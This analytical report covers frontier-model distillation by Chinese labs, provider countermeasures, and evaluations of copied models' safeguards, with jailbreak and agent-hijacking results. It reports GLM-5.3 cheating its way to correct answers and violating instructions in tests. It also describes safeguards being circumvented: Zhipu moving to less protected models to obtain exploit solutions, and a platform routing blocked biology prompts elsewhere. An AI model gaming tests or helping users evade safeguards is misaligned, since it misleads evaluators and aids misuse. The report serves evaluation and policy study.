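Earlier tests mostly assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on every answer unchanged. Libon and colleagues used the same 5,231 mathematics problems and models as the original study of antidistillation sampling, but let the attacker clean up the answers on its own computers. This alone significantly raised the accuracy of the student, the model trained on those answers. They also varied the number of requests and whether the attacker could write the beginning of the model's reply, which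 some APIs allow and call prefilling. Their assessment of the defence changed with these assumptions.

A company that sends millions of requests has a far larger budget than the attackers in most of these experiments. Jiang's negative results should still hold against such a company, because a defence that fails against a simple attacker will also fail against a capable one. The positive results are less certain to hold. Libon and colleagues warn that regulators and courts may rely on a defence that has passed only an easy test, and that this false assurance could be worse than having no defence.

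### Costs for honest customers

In February, Anthropic said it was developing countermeasures that wouldn't degrade the experience for legitimate customers. Preserved thinking has fallen somewhat short of that goal. Many developers' programs shorten long conversations by summarising the early messages, and others add reminders or change the available tools partway through. These programs now get errors unless their developers rewrite them or let the API discard Claude's earlier reasoning. Discarding it can significantly increase the number of output tokens the customer pays for.

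Protecting privacy can also become more complicated, because a developer who removes a password or personal data from a conversation's history must also remove every thinking block after that data first appeared. On the other hand, an unchanged history lets the API reuse earlier processing more often, which saves time and money. Tying blocks to an account also keeps a leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

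Wrongly blocked requests should cost most honest customers little. A business that sends 100,000 coding requests a month to Opus 5.5, each with a 20,000-token prompt, pays $8,000 for input at the full price. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, the business pays $8 for 100 refusals. The interruptions probably matter more than the money, since one refusal can halt an automated job that has been running for hours. They are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since a researcher who studies how models reason would probably trigger the classifier more often than an accountant.

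Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At Claude Opus 5's list prices, a trillion tokens would cost $5 million if all input and $25 million if all output. Anthropic probably lost less than list prices suggest, because repeated input is cheaper, some operators pay with stolen cards, and Anthropic saves the cost of running the model. Still, 许 reports Anthropic's complaint that distillers are paying customers, so a provider has a financial reason to do nothing.

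### Worse answers without warning

The US agencies have suggested that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. If a provider openly blocks a request, the distiller knows it has failed and can try something else, but if the provider secretly makes the answers worse, the distiller may waste months training on them. However, an honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers, and wouldn't know to appeal.

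Anthropic faced this objection in June over a related safeguard. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and safeguards. In it, Anthropic announced hidden measures that would make Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, for example by altering their prompts. Anthropic expected these to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its measures against distillation attempts, however, would be visible to the user.

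Researchers objected strongly to these safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that frontier model development is extremely hard to distinguish from other AI research, including much safety research, and that Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged harmless requests. A researcher whose request was wrongly flagged might publish a false result about what a model can do, or abandon an idea that would have worked.

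Anthropic apologised within days, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Anthropic has also used a hidden measure against distillation. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions. These fake tools presumably contaminate saved transcripts while making little difference to honest programmers. This would be easier to justify than giving customers worse answers, but customers still couldn't tell that their sessions had been altered.

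### Other providers and displacement

Other leading American companies also hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of the reasoning from its o-series models, according to Libon and colleagues, and Google's Gemini now hides its full reasoning too, Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects. Anthropic removed prefilling from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, but DeepSeek's API supports it.

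These similarities don't show that the companies are equally well protected. OpenAI and Google may have classifiers and account limits as strict as Anthropic's, but neither has published comparable figures for how much these defences reduce extraction. A provider may also summarise its model's reasoning for purposes other than preventing copying, such as speed.

Anthropic warns that distillers can turn to less protected models, which could undo one company's efforts. This is plausible because the laboratories that the US agencies named had already collected answers from several American providers. Lambert says that most distillation is fairly routine work, such as cleaning up existing data, which many companies' models can do. Distillers should be able to move that work to another provider easily, but reasoning traces from the best coding model are harder to replace.

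Displacement would make Anthropic's figure a poor guide to the overall effect. Suppose a laboratory used to collect 10 million reasoning traces from Claude, Anthropic cut this to 500,000, and the laboratory got another 6 million from a different provider. Anthropic would report a 95% reduction, but the laboratory's total would have fallen by only 35%. The replacement traces might also be less useful if the other provider's model were weaker. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether displacement has happened, because the companies haven't published a joint count of extraction before and after October.

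### Sharing signals

Providers could detect sooner when attackers move from one provider to another by sharing what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators, and the clearest public result of such sharing is better attribution of the February campaigns. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it hoped the details would help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms.

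The public reports don't give the number of accounts one company banned because of another's information, or how much sooner it found them. Shared indicators can also go out of date quickly. A network address or payment card helps only while the operator keeps using it, but a description of how a campaign behaves may stay useful after the operator has replaced both.

Cooperation with cloud platforms has extended preserved thinking and the charges for blocked requests to those platforms, so a distiller can't avoid these defences just by switching to a cloud account.

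Since 20 October, a company that resells access to Claude has been able to tell Anthropic which of its customers each request is for, so Anthropic can ban one customer without cutting off the whole reseller. This should make it easier to act against a distiller hiding among a reseller's honest customers. But it depends on the reseller identifying its customers truthfully, and an operator that runs a proxy network for distillers could invent customers as easily as it invents accounts.

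## Tests of whether distilled models keep safeguards

A laboratory that collects enough answers despite these defences may build a model that helps with requests the original would refuse. In February, Anthropic warned that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and by September it stated as fact that safeguards do not transfer. Several Chinese models have proved easier to misuse than American ones, with some exceptions, but it is much harder to show that distillation is the reason.

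### Why a copy might be less protected

Claude's outside filters and account bans don't carry over to a copy, because they aren't in the answers it trains on. This is hard to dispute, since American developers can detach these protections from their own models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it measured the full abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outside filters off. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

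Claude has also learned to refuse some requests, and a student model could learn this by imitation, but only if its developer keeps refusals in the training data. Most of the reported campaigns targeted coding and reasoning, where refusals are rare, and a developer who finds a refusal in the data will probably delete it as a failed answer. A developer who wanted refusals could easily send Claude harmful requests and train the student on the replies. DeepSeek did something similar for its own purposes when it had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents.

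Companies that copy a model can also train their own version to refuse harmful requests, and some put more effort into this than others. Safety training costs money and can make a model less useful to honest customers. But companies that sell to businesses have a reason to do it, because their customers don't want a model that embarrasses them or leaks their data.

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone who runs one on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters or retrain the model to refuse less. CAISI therefore treats its results for such models as a lower limit on how easily people can misuse them. This serious weakness has nothing to do with copying, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models have it too.

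### Can a model that refuses teach another to comply?

A student model can comply with harmful requests even if its teacher refuses them, because it doesn't need a teacher to learn compliance. Developers train models to refuse late in training, and a model that hasn't learned to refuse will attempt most of the instructions it gets, though the student lacks the skill to carry them out well.

A distilled model could learn harmful skills directly, for example by training on working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) that the teacher model wrote. Safeguards on the teacher prevent much of this. The distilled model could also learn general skills, such as reading unfamiliar code or carrying out a long plan, and apply them to something harmful. Fixing a crash and writing an exploit both require working out why a program mishandles certain input, so training on examples of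 repairs can also help a model write exploits.

The chance that a model gives useful help with a harmful task is:

chance of useful help = chance that it complies × chance that it succeeds if it complies

Suppose a student model complies with 90% of harmful coding requests and succeeds at 10% of those, so it gives useful help 9% of the time. After training on a teacher's ordinary coding answers, it still complies with 90% but succeeds at 30% of those, so useful help rises to 27%. The teacher might comply with only 1% and succeed at 50% of those, giving useful help 0.5% of the time. Distillation made the student more dangerous by making it more capable, without removing any safeguards, because it never had any.

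Anthropic says its own research found that models distilled from a frontier model gained dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the gain or the design of the experiments, so it's hard to tell how worrying the result is. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) also found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's outputs can give it some of the harmful capability that the safeguards are meant to withhold.

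The objection is still partly right. General reasoning is less of a substitute for specific knowledge, such as the practical details of a laboratory procedure that few people have written down. If a teacher model refuses to discuss those details and the student model can't find them elsewhere, the teacher's safeguards should limit the student too. Such safeguards probably protect less in software, where a model can test an approach and revise it.

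### What students pick up in experiments

An experimenter could test whether distillation weakens safeguards by training two copies of the same base model, one on a teacher model's answers with refusals left out and the other on the same amount of other material. The second copy needs this training because further training of any kind can change how a model behaves. The experimenter would then give both copies the same harmful requests. A third copy, trained on teacher data that included refusals, would show how much leaving them out matters.

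Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They took Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Llama then gave harmful answers to 16.1% of 330 test requests, up from 0.3% before the extra training. Training on the same data raised the rate for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%.

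The experiment also included Dolly, a similar set of instructions with answers written by people, and training on it weakened the safeguards about as much. The models seem to have lost some of their refusals because they were trained further on other material, and the source of the answers made little difference. A laboratory that trained a model on its own programmers' work could therefore have the same problem as one that distilled a rival's model, and either could reduce it by adding safety training afterwards.

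More recently, DeepSeek trained existing open-weight models on answers from its R1 model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the distilled models were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. R1's own safeguards were weak, so this doesn't show whether distilling from a well-protected model would also make models less safe. There was also no comparison model trained on an equal amount of human-written reasoning.

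A student model can also learn better behaviour from its teacher. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that Meta's original LLaMA models, which had no safety training, produced less toxic text after being trained on ChatGPT's answers. The student's starting point may explain why this result differs from the Llama 2 one. A model with no safeguards can gain some by imitating a safer model, but one that already refuses harmful requests can stop doing so if its new training examples never call for a refusal.

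Some traits even pass from one model to another through data that has no visible connection to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies could also pass through numbers. But the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Claude and a Chinese laboratory's model have different origins, so Claude's caution is unlikely to reach the laboratory's model this way.

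None of these experiments used a strongly safeguarded frontier model as the teacher and a leading commercial model as the student. Anthropic could get closer to that setup than most, because it has already trained student models on Claude's reasoning to compare full traces with summaries. It could give those models a standard set of harmful requests before and after the training and publish the results. That would test its claim much better than comparing Claude with a rival's finished product.

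### Tests of Chinese models

In 2025, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V3.1, R1 and R1-0528 models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95 to 100% of tests with public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. American models complied in 5 to 12% of tests. The American models included gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so the evaluation did not simply compare open models with closed ones.

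CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible than leading American ones. Resistance to hijacking mainly protects a model's own users, so developers have a stronger commercial reason to provide it than to make models refuse requests that might harm other people.

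The results for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which CAISI evaluated in July 2026, were more mixed.

| What CAISI tested | How | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak |
| Developing exploits | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages, with no openly malicious purpose | Never refused |
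| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, alone and with public jailbreaks | Complied more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 attacks for each combination of 4 harmful tasks and 3 routes: emails, calendar events and documents | No successful attack |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Software searched for attacks that worked on each model, using one task and one route | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones |

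GLM-5.2's refusals in the cyber tests depended heavily on how CAISI presented the task. An attacker has little reason to announce a malicious purpose, so the ten exploit tasks are probably more informative than the 30 openly malicious requests. But with only ten independent tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 26% even if the model refused none.

The jailbreaks that got past GLM-5.2's refusals tended to make its answers vaguer, with less relevant detail. By contrast, *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding while complying with jailbreaks. It also found that three kinds of attack got past the model's internal safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

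FAR.AI used DeepSeek's official API, so its results include the effect of any filters DeepSeek applied there. CAISI instead downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without outside filters, as a malicious user could. It tested the American models with the filters that customers normally encounter. This is a reasonable way to compare what a malicious user could get from each model, but it doesn't show how much of the American models' advantage comes from filters, which a student can't imitate, rather than from training, which it might.

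These evaluations also can't show that copying made a model less safe, because nobody tested a version of the same model trained without the copied answers. A developer that copies other companies' models may spend less on safety. It may also have trained its model on so much new material that earlier refusals faded, as in the Alpaca experiment. Anthropic has accused the developers of both DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 of copying, so the wide gap between these models suggests that the developer's own choices matter a lot.

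The timing also makes GLM-5.2 an unclear example of a model distilled from Claude. Zhipu released it on 16 June, and Anthropic dates the Zhipu exchanges it counted to June and July, so much of that material may have come too late to train it. GLM-5.2 could still have been trained on earlier answers that Anthropic didn't report.

### GLM-5.3 and cyber skills

Anthropic says that before Zhipu released its next model, GLM-5.3, the company's researchers used public data on software vulnerabilities to make capture-the-flag challenges, practice puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. According to Anthropic, they wanted an American model to solve the puzzles so that they could train on the solutions.

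Zhipu first tried Fable, but Anthropic's cyber safeguards degraded the attempt and it eventually gave up on the model. Its employees then switched to another American laboratory's top model and to Claude Opus 4.6, explicitly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The other laboratory's model solved the puzzles, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its work.

This is the clearest reported case of a laboratory trying to copy an offensive skill directly, and it suggests that safeguards on the teacher matter. Fable's safeguards kept Zhipu from getting what it wanted from Fable, but not from getting similar material elsewhere, so the protection was only as good as that of the least protected model that could produce the material. Capture-the-flag puzzles are also standard practice for people who defend computer systems, so it is hard to filter them out without hindering legitimate training.

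Zhipu treated GLM-5.3 as potentially dangerous. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced the model in August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of open weights for safety reasons.

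Zhipu did add safeguards, but only the refusal training is built into the model's weights. When people run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, Zhipu's screening and monitoring no longer apply.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested the safeguards that remained in GLM-5.3. Simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. However, Anthropic chose the attacks and had a commercial interest in the result, and Claude's safeguards included filters outside the model. Running GLM-5.3 behind those filters would show how much of the gap comes from the model itself. The practical problem would remain, because a malicious user would never install the filters.

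CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests, so GLM-5.3 seems worse at refusing. The cyber training between the two versions might have eroded refusals, but the tests of the two models used different attacks and tasks. A fair comparison would run the same test on both.

#### How capable the model became

Zhipu's own figures put GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen report these scores:

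| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming that they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The gap widened in the last four hours, when GLM-5.3 completed another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 completed another 66. This suggests that GLM-5.3 did well on the easier tasks and then struggled with the rest.

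Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a big step up from earlier open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, it built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The difference is too small to say with confidence which model is better.

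*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks. In separate evaluations, it violated its instructions. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, so testers need to check how it got each answer. Cheating is also a different weakness from complying with harmful requests, so tests that measure only refusals would miss it.

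#### How much came from copying

GLM-5.3's skills don't show how much Zhipu gained from other companies' models. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Abdullahi attributes the model's improvement to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach an existing model particular skills, rather than to a new underlying model. Distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers, normally happens during post-training, so both explanations can be true.

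Zhipu is well placed to run the missing comparison because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base. It could repeat the post-training, replacing the answers from American models with an equal amount of its own data, and test the result for cyber skill and refusals. If skill dropped and refusals stayed the same, copying would have made the original model more capable without making it refuse less. If refusals improved, Anthropic would have evidence that the copied data itself weakened them.

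Some evidence suggests that Zhipu has sources of skill other than imitation. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues from cybersecurity tests that a Chinese model can outperform its alleged teacher. For example, GLM 5.1, an earlier Zhipu model, beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a private test. Imitation alone would not normally produce that result, though a student can overtake one teacher by learning from several, training only on the best answers, or practising on its own. The teacher may also score low because it refuses a task it is able to do.

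#### What users have done with it

Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that defenders can use the model too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be overstated. It cites a joint American and British evaluation of another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which failed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best proprietary models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. This result is less reassuring about GLM-5.3 than about Kimi K3, because GLM-5.3 often built working exploits in Anthropic's tests.

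According to Blanco's summary of Nathan Lambert's argument, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the model's weights. This is weak evidence of safety because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a model running on the attacker's own computers leaves no account for a provider to investigate.

Some people look for more permissive models when a safeguarded one refuses. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists, some at military institutions, whose developers used other companies' models for biology prompts that Claude would block. Before deploying an update, the developers ran a test that failed if any of those prompts reached Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether the other models were distilled, and it made no difference to these users.

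## How far copying narrows the lead that containment depends on

Capability containment means keeping a dangerous AI skill, such as building working cyberattacks, within the control of those who guard it. Containment mostly just delays the skill's spread, because other developers usually build models with the same skill within a year or so, and some of them publish the weights. Copying shortens that delay, so defences against copying are valuable to the extent that they restore it.

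### Containment as delay

The lead is the time between a guarded model gaining a dangerous skill and an unguarded one having it. A provider can filter requests to a guarded model, ban its users or withdraw it. Unguarded models are usually open-weight, because anyone can run open-weight models without those controls.

Suppose a rival would need 12 months to match a skill by itself, and copying cuts this to 6. If the provider's defences undo half of that gain, the rival takes 9 months, so the defences have delayed it by 3. But if the rival would have needed only 6 months without copying, the same defences would not have delayed it at all, however many accounts the provider banned.

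*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the lead as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare. These defenders can use the models to find and fix flaws in their own software, then send the fixes to users. If they fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 53% would be left after 6 months, 39% after 9 and 28% after 12.

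Fixes have to reach users quickly, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a test on the Firefox browser. In it, the AI model GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers could use the extra months to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and getting it to users. Organisations that can't update quickly could replace their oldest systems or disconnect them from the internet.

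### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then estimates how long ago the leading models reached a trailing model's current score. AISI makes a similar comparison with its own cyber tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports a less formal estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

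| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and leading models, general ability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Amodei, May 2026 | China and the US, most dangerous cyber skills | 6 to 12 months |
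| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro against closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't form a trend, because they compare different models on different skills. Some Chinese models are closed, and some open-weight models are American.

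Most of them also describe the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Containment depends on the catch-up time, which has to be forecast. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best models from February. It warned that this result didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

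Early evidence comes from GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu published four to five months after that jump. In Anthropic's tests, it built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. That is only one kind of test, and Epoch's broader cyber index puts the model somewhat further behind.

The measured gap also depends on whether the benchmark is public or private. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to the ECI, Epoch's four months would be closer to eight. AISI's figures may slightly overstate the gap, because AISI didn't tune its software to get the best out of the open-weight models.

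A model can catch up on general benchmarks and still lag on dangerous skills. Ten weeks after Amodei's estimate, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios describes as rivalling Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on key benchmarks. But Kimi K3 failed all 41 ExploitBench tasks in the American and British evaluation. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. That seems right for containment, since a model six months behind is dangerous if the leading models were already dangerous six months ago.

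### How much of the narrowing comes from copying

The NSA, CISA and FBI called copying the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the November Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

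The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because one factor among five could still be the largest. Neither gave a figure in the story. Both also have an interest in the answer. The official's government, for example, was pressing China to restrain its developers.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American technology and security think tank SCSP, uses the ECI to track the gap between US and Chinese models. It gives approximate gaps of 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of 5.

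Most of the narrowing therefore happened before the large campaigns that Anthropic counted in 2026. Earlier copying may still have contributed. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training R1 on reasoning traces from OpenAI's models, and nobody has published a count of the exchanges involved. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering gains and warns that "convergence does not establish causation".

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* offers an explanation for why the gap keeps opening and closing. A leading laboratory jumps ahead by introducing a new kind of model, such as one that reasons at length or works as an agent. Others then work out what it did and reproduce it, and distillation speeds them up. On this account, rivals would still catch up without distillation, but later.

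America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* makes the stronger claim that a consistent lag of a few months fits a cycle of copying and release better than independent innovation. But the lag since 2023 has ranged from 4 to 14 months, which isn't very consistent, and a steady lag could have other causes. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), suggests that the lag has stayed similar because the difference in computing power has too. Ho also notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months, so imitating a published idea can evidently be fast even without harvesting a rival's answers.

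#### More exchanges, better models?

If copying were the main cause of the narrowing lead, the companies that copied most might be expected to have the best models, but the public figures don't show this. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies in Anthropic's February report, but Sokhansanj points out that its models are among China's most powerful.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 146.5, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from the following month, scores 148.2. The error ranges overlap almost completely, although Moonshot had more than 20 times as many recorded exchanges as DeepSeek. Anthropic later attributed over 40 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Zhipu, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

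This comparison is too crude to show that copying doesn't help. Anthropic counts only what it detects on its own service, DeepSeek may have relied more on other providers, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. A company with a weaker model also has more reason to copy, which would hide the benefit. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, and whether existing open-weight models could give the same help.

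#### Lambert's and Epoch's estimates

Nathan Lambert tried to estimate in Interconnects in February how much the companies would benefit from the data they collected. Moonshot and MiniMax would have gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens between them if each exchange averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage of training. Lambert thought the data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, especially for agentic work, where Claude was then unusually good.

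Even so, Lambert doubted that copying was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' skill at post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its benefit as a time gap. The volumes have since grown a great deal. By the same arithmetic, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though many would be repeated context. Lambert also called quantity a crude measure, because working out how to use another model's answers is a research problem.

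Ho's essay for Epoch AI is the most direct attempt to quantify the benefit of copying. Ho estimates that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so a saving of that size would narrow the gap without closing it.

The evidence for "several-fold" is thin, as Ho says. On one science benchmark, the Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers matched models trained with several times more computing. On a mathematics benchmark, they matched or beat models trained with hundreds of times more. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the test. Olmo 3 beat similar open models on a range of benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit.

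A rough conversion shows what such savings could mean in months. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for any given skill sixfold each year, and that a rival with less computing simply has to wait until the skill becomes cheap enough:

wait in months = 12 × ln(computing gap) / ln(6)

A rival facing a tenfold gap in computing would need about 15 months to catch up. Copying would shorten that to about 11 months if it halved the computing needed, or to about 8 months if it cut the computing needed to a third, reducing the lead by four to seven months. These estimates depend on an assumed rate of progress and ignore everything else a rival can borrow, but they show that copying could matter a great deal even when the rival does most of the work itself.

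### What copying can't supply

A developer still needs computing power to train on the answers it collects. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. This suggests that computing limits Moonshot at least as much as a shortage of Claude's answers does, although a longer gap between releases doesn't necessarily mean that Moonshot would fall further behind.

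Restrictions on chips and on copying now overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American rules on overseas data centres and tighter blocking by OpenAI and Anthropic are together delaying models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5. This is some of the first public evidence that blocking slows rivals down, but the chip rules may account for most of the delay.

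The distiller also needs new answers to copy each new skill the teacher model gains. It can reuse old transcripts many times. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to AsiaOne. But a distiller can't use o1's answers to copy skills that only later models have. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

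Each new model gives its provider another chance to block copying. The first months after release probably matter most, because few other models yet have the same skills for distillers to copy. Lambert expected Claude's advantage in agentic work to fade within months, after which distillers could get similar answers from other models.

Some skills also require the student model to practise through reinforcement learning, so a laboratory needs its own training tasks and the computing power to run them. Exploit-building probably suits this kind of practice, because software can check whether an attack worked. Copied solutions can give the student a better start, but a laboratory with enough tasks and computing power could keep improving its model after a provider cuts off its access. Defences against copying could then only partly preserve the provider's lead.

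### One release is permanent

A provider has to keep blocking copiers for as long as its model offers something they want. In the campaigns that Just Security describes, copiers replaced banned accounts within hours. After a single open-weight release, people can keep copies on private systems, remove whatever safeguards the model has and share it with others. AISI says that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model.

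Suppose each of three providers has a 90% chance of holding off copiers in any month. The chance that all three succeed for a year is 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. That figure overstates the problem because one bad month gives a distiller only some of the data it wants, and the provider can recover the next month. Once the finished model is released, nobody can recover in the same way. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, a short delay compared with a lead of several months.

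A released model may become less dangerous over time, because attacks that depend on particular flaws stop working once users install the fixes. But attackers can still use it to look for new flaws, and it may be cheap to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the cheapest model got less far.

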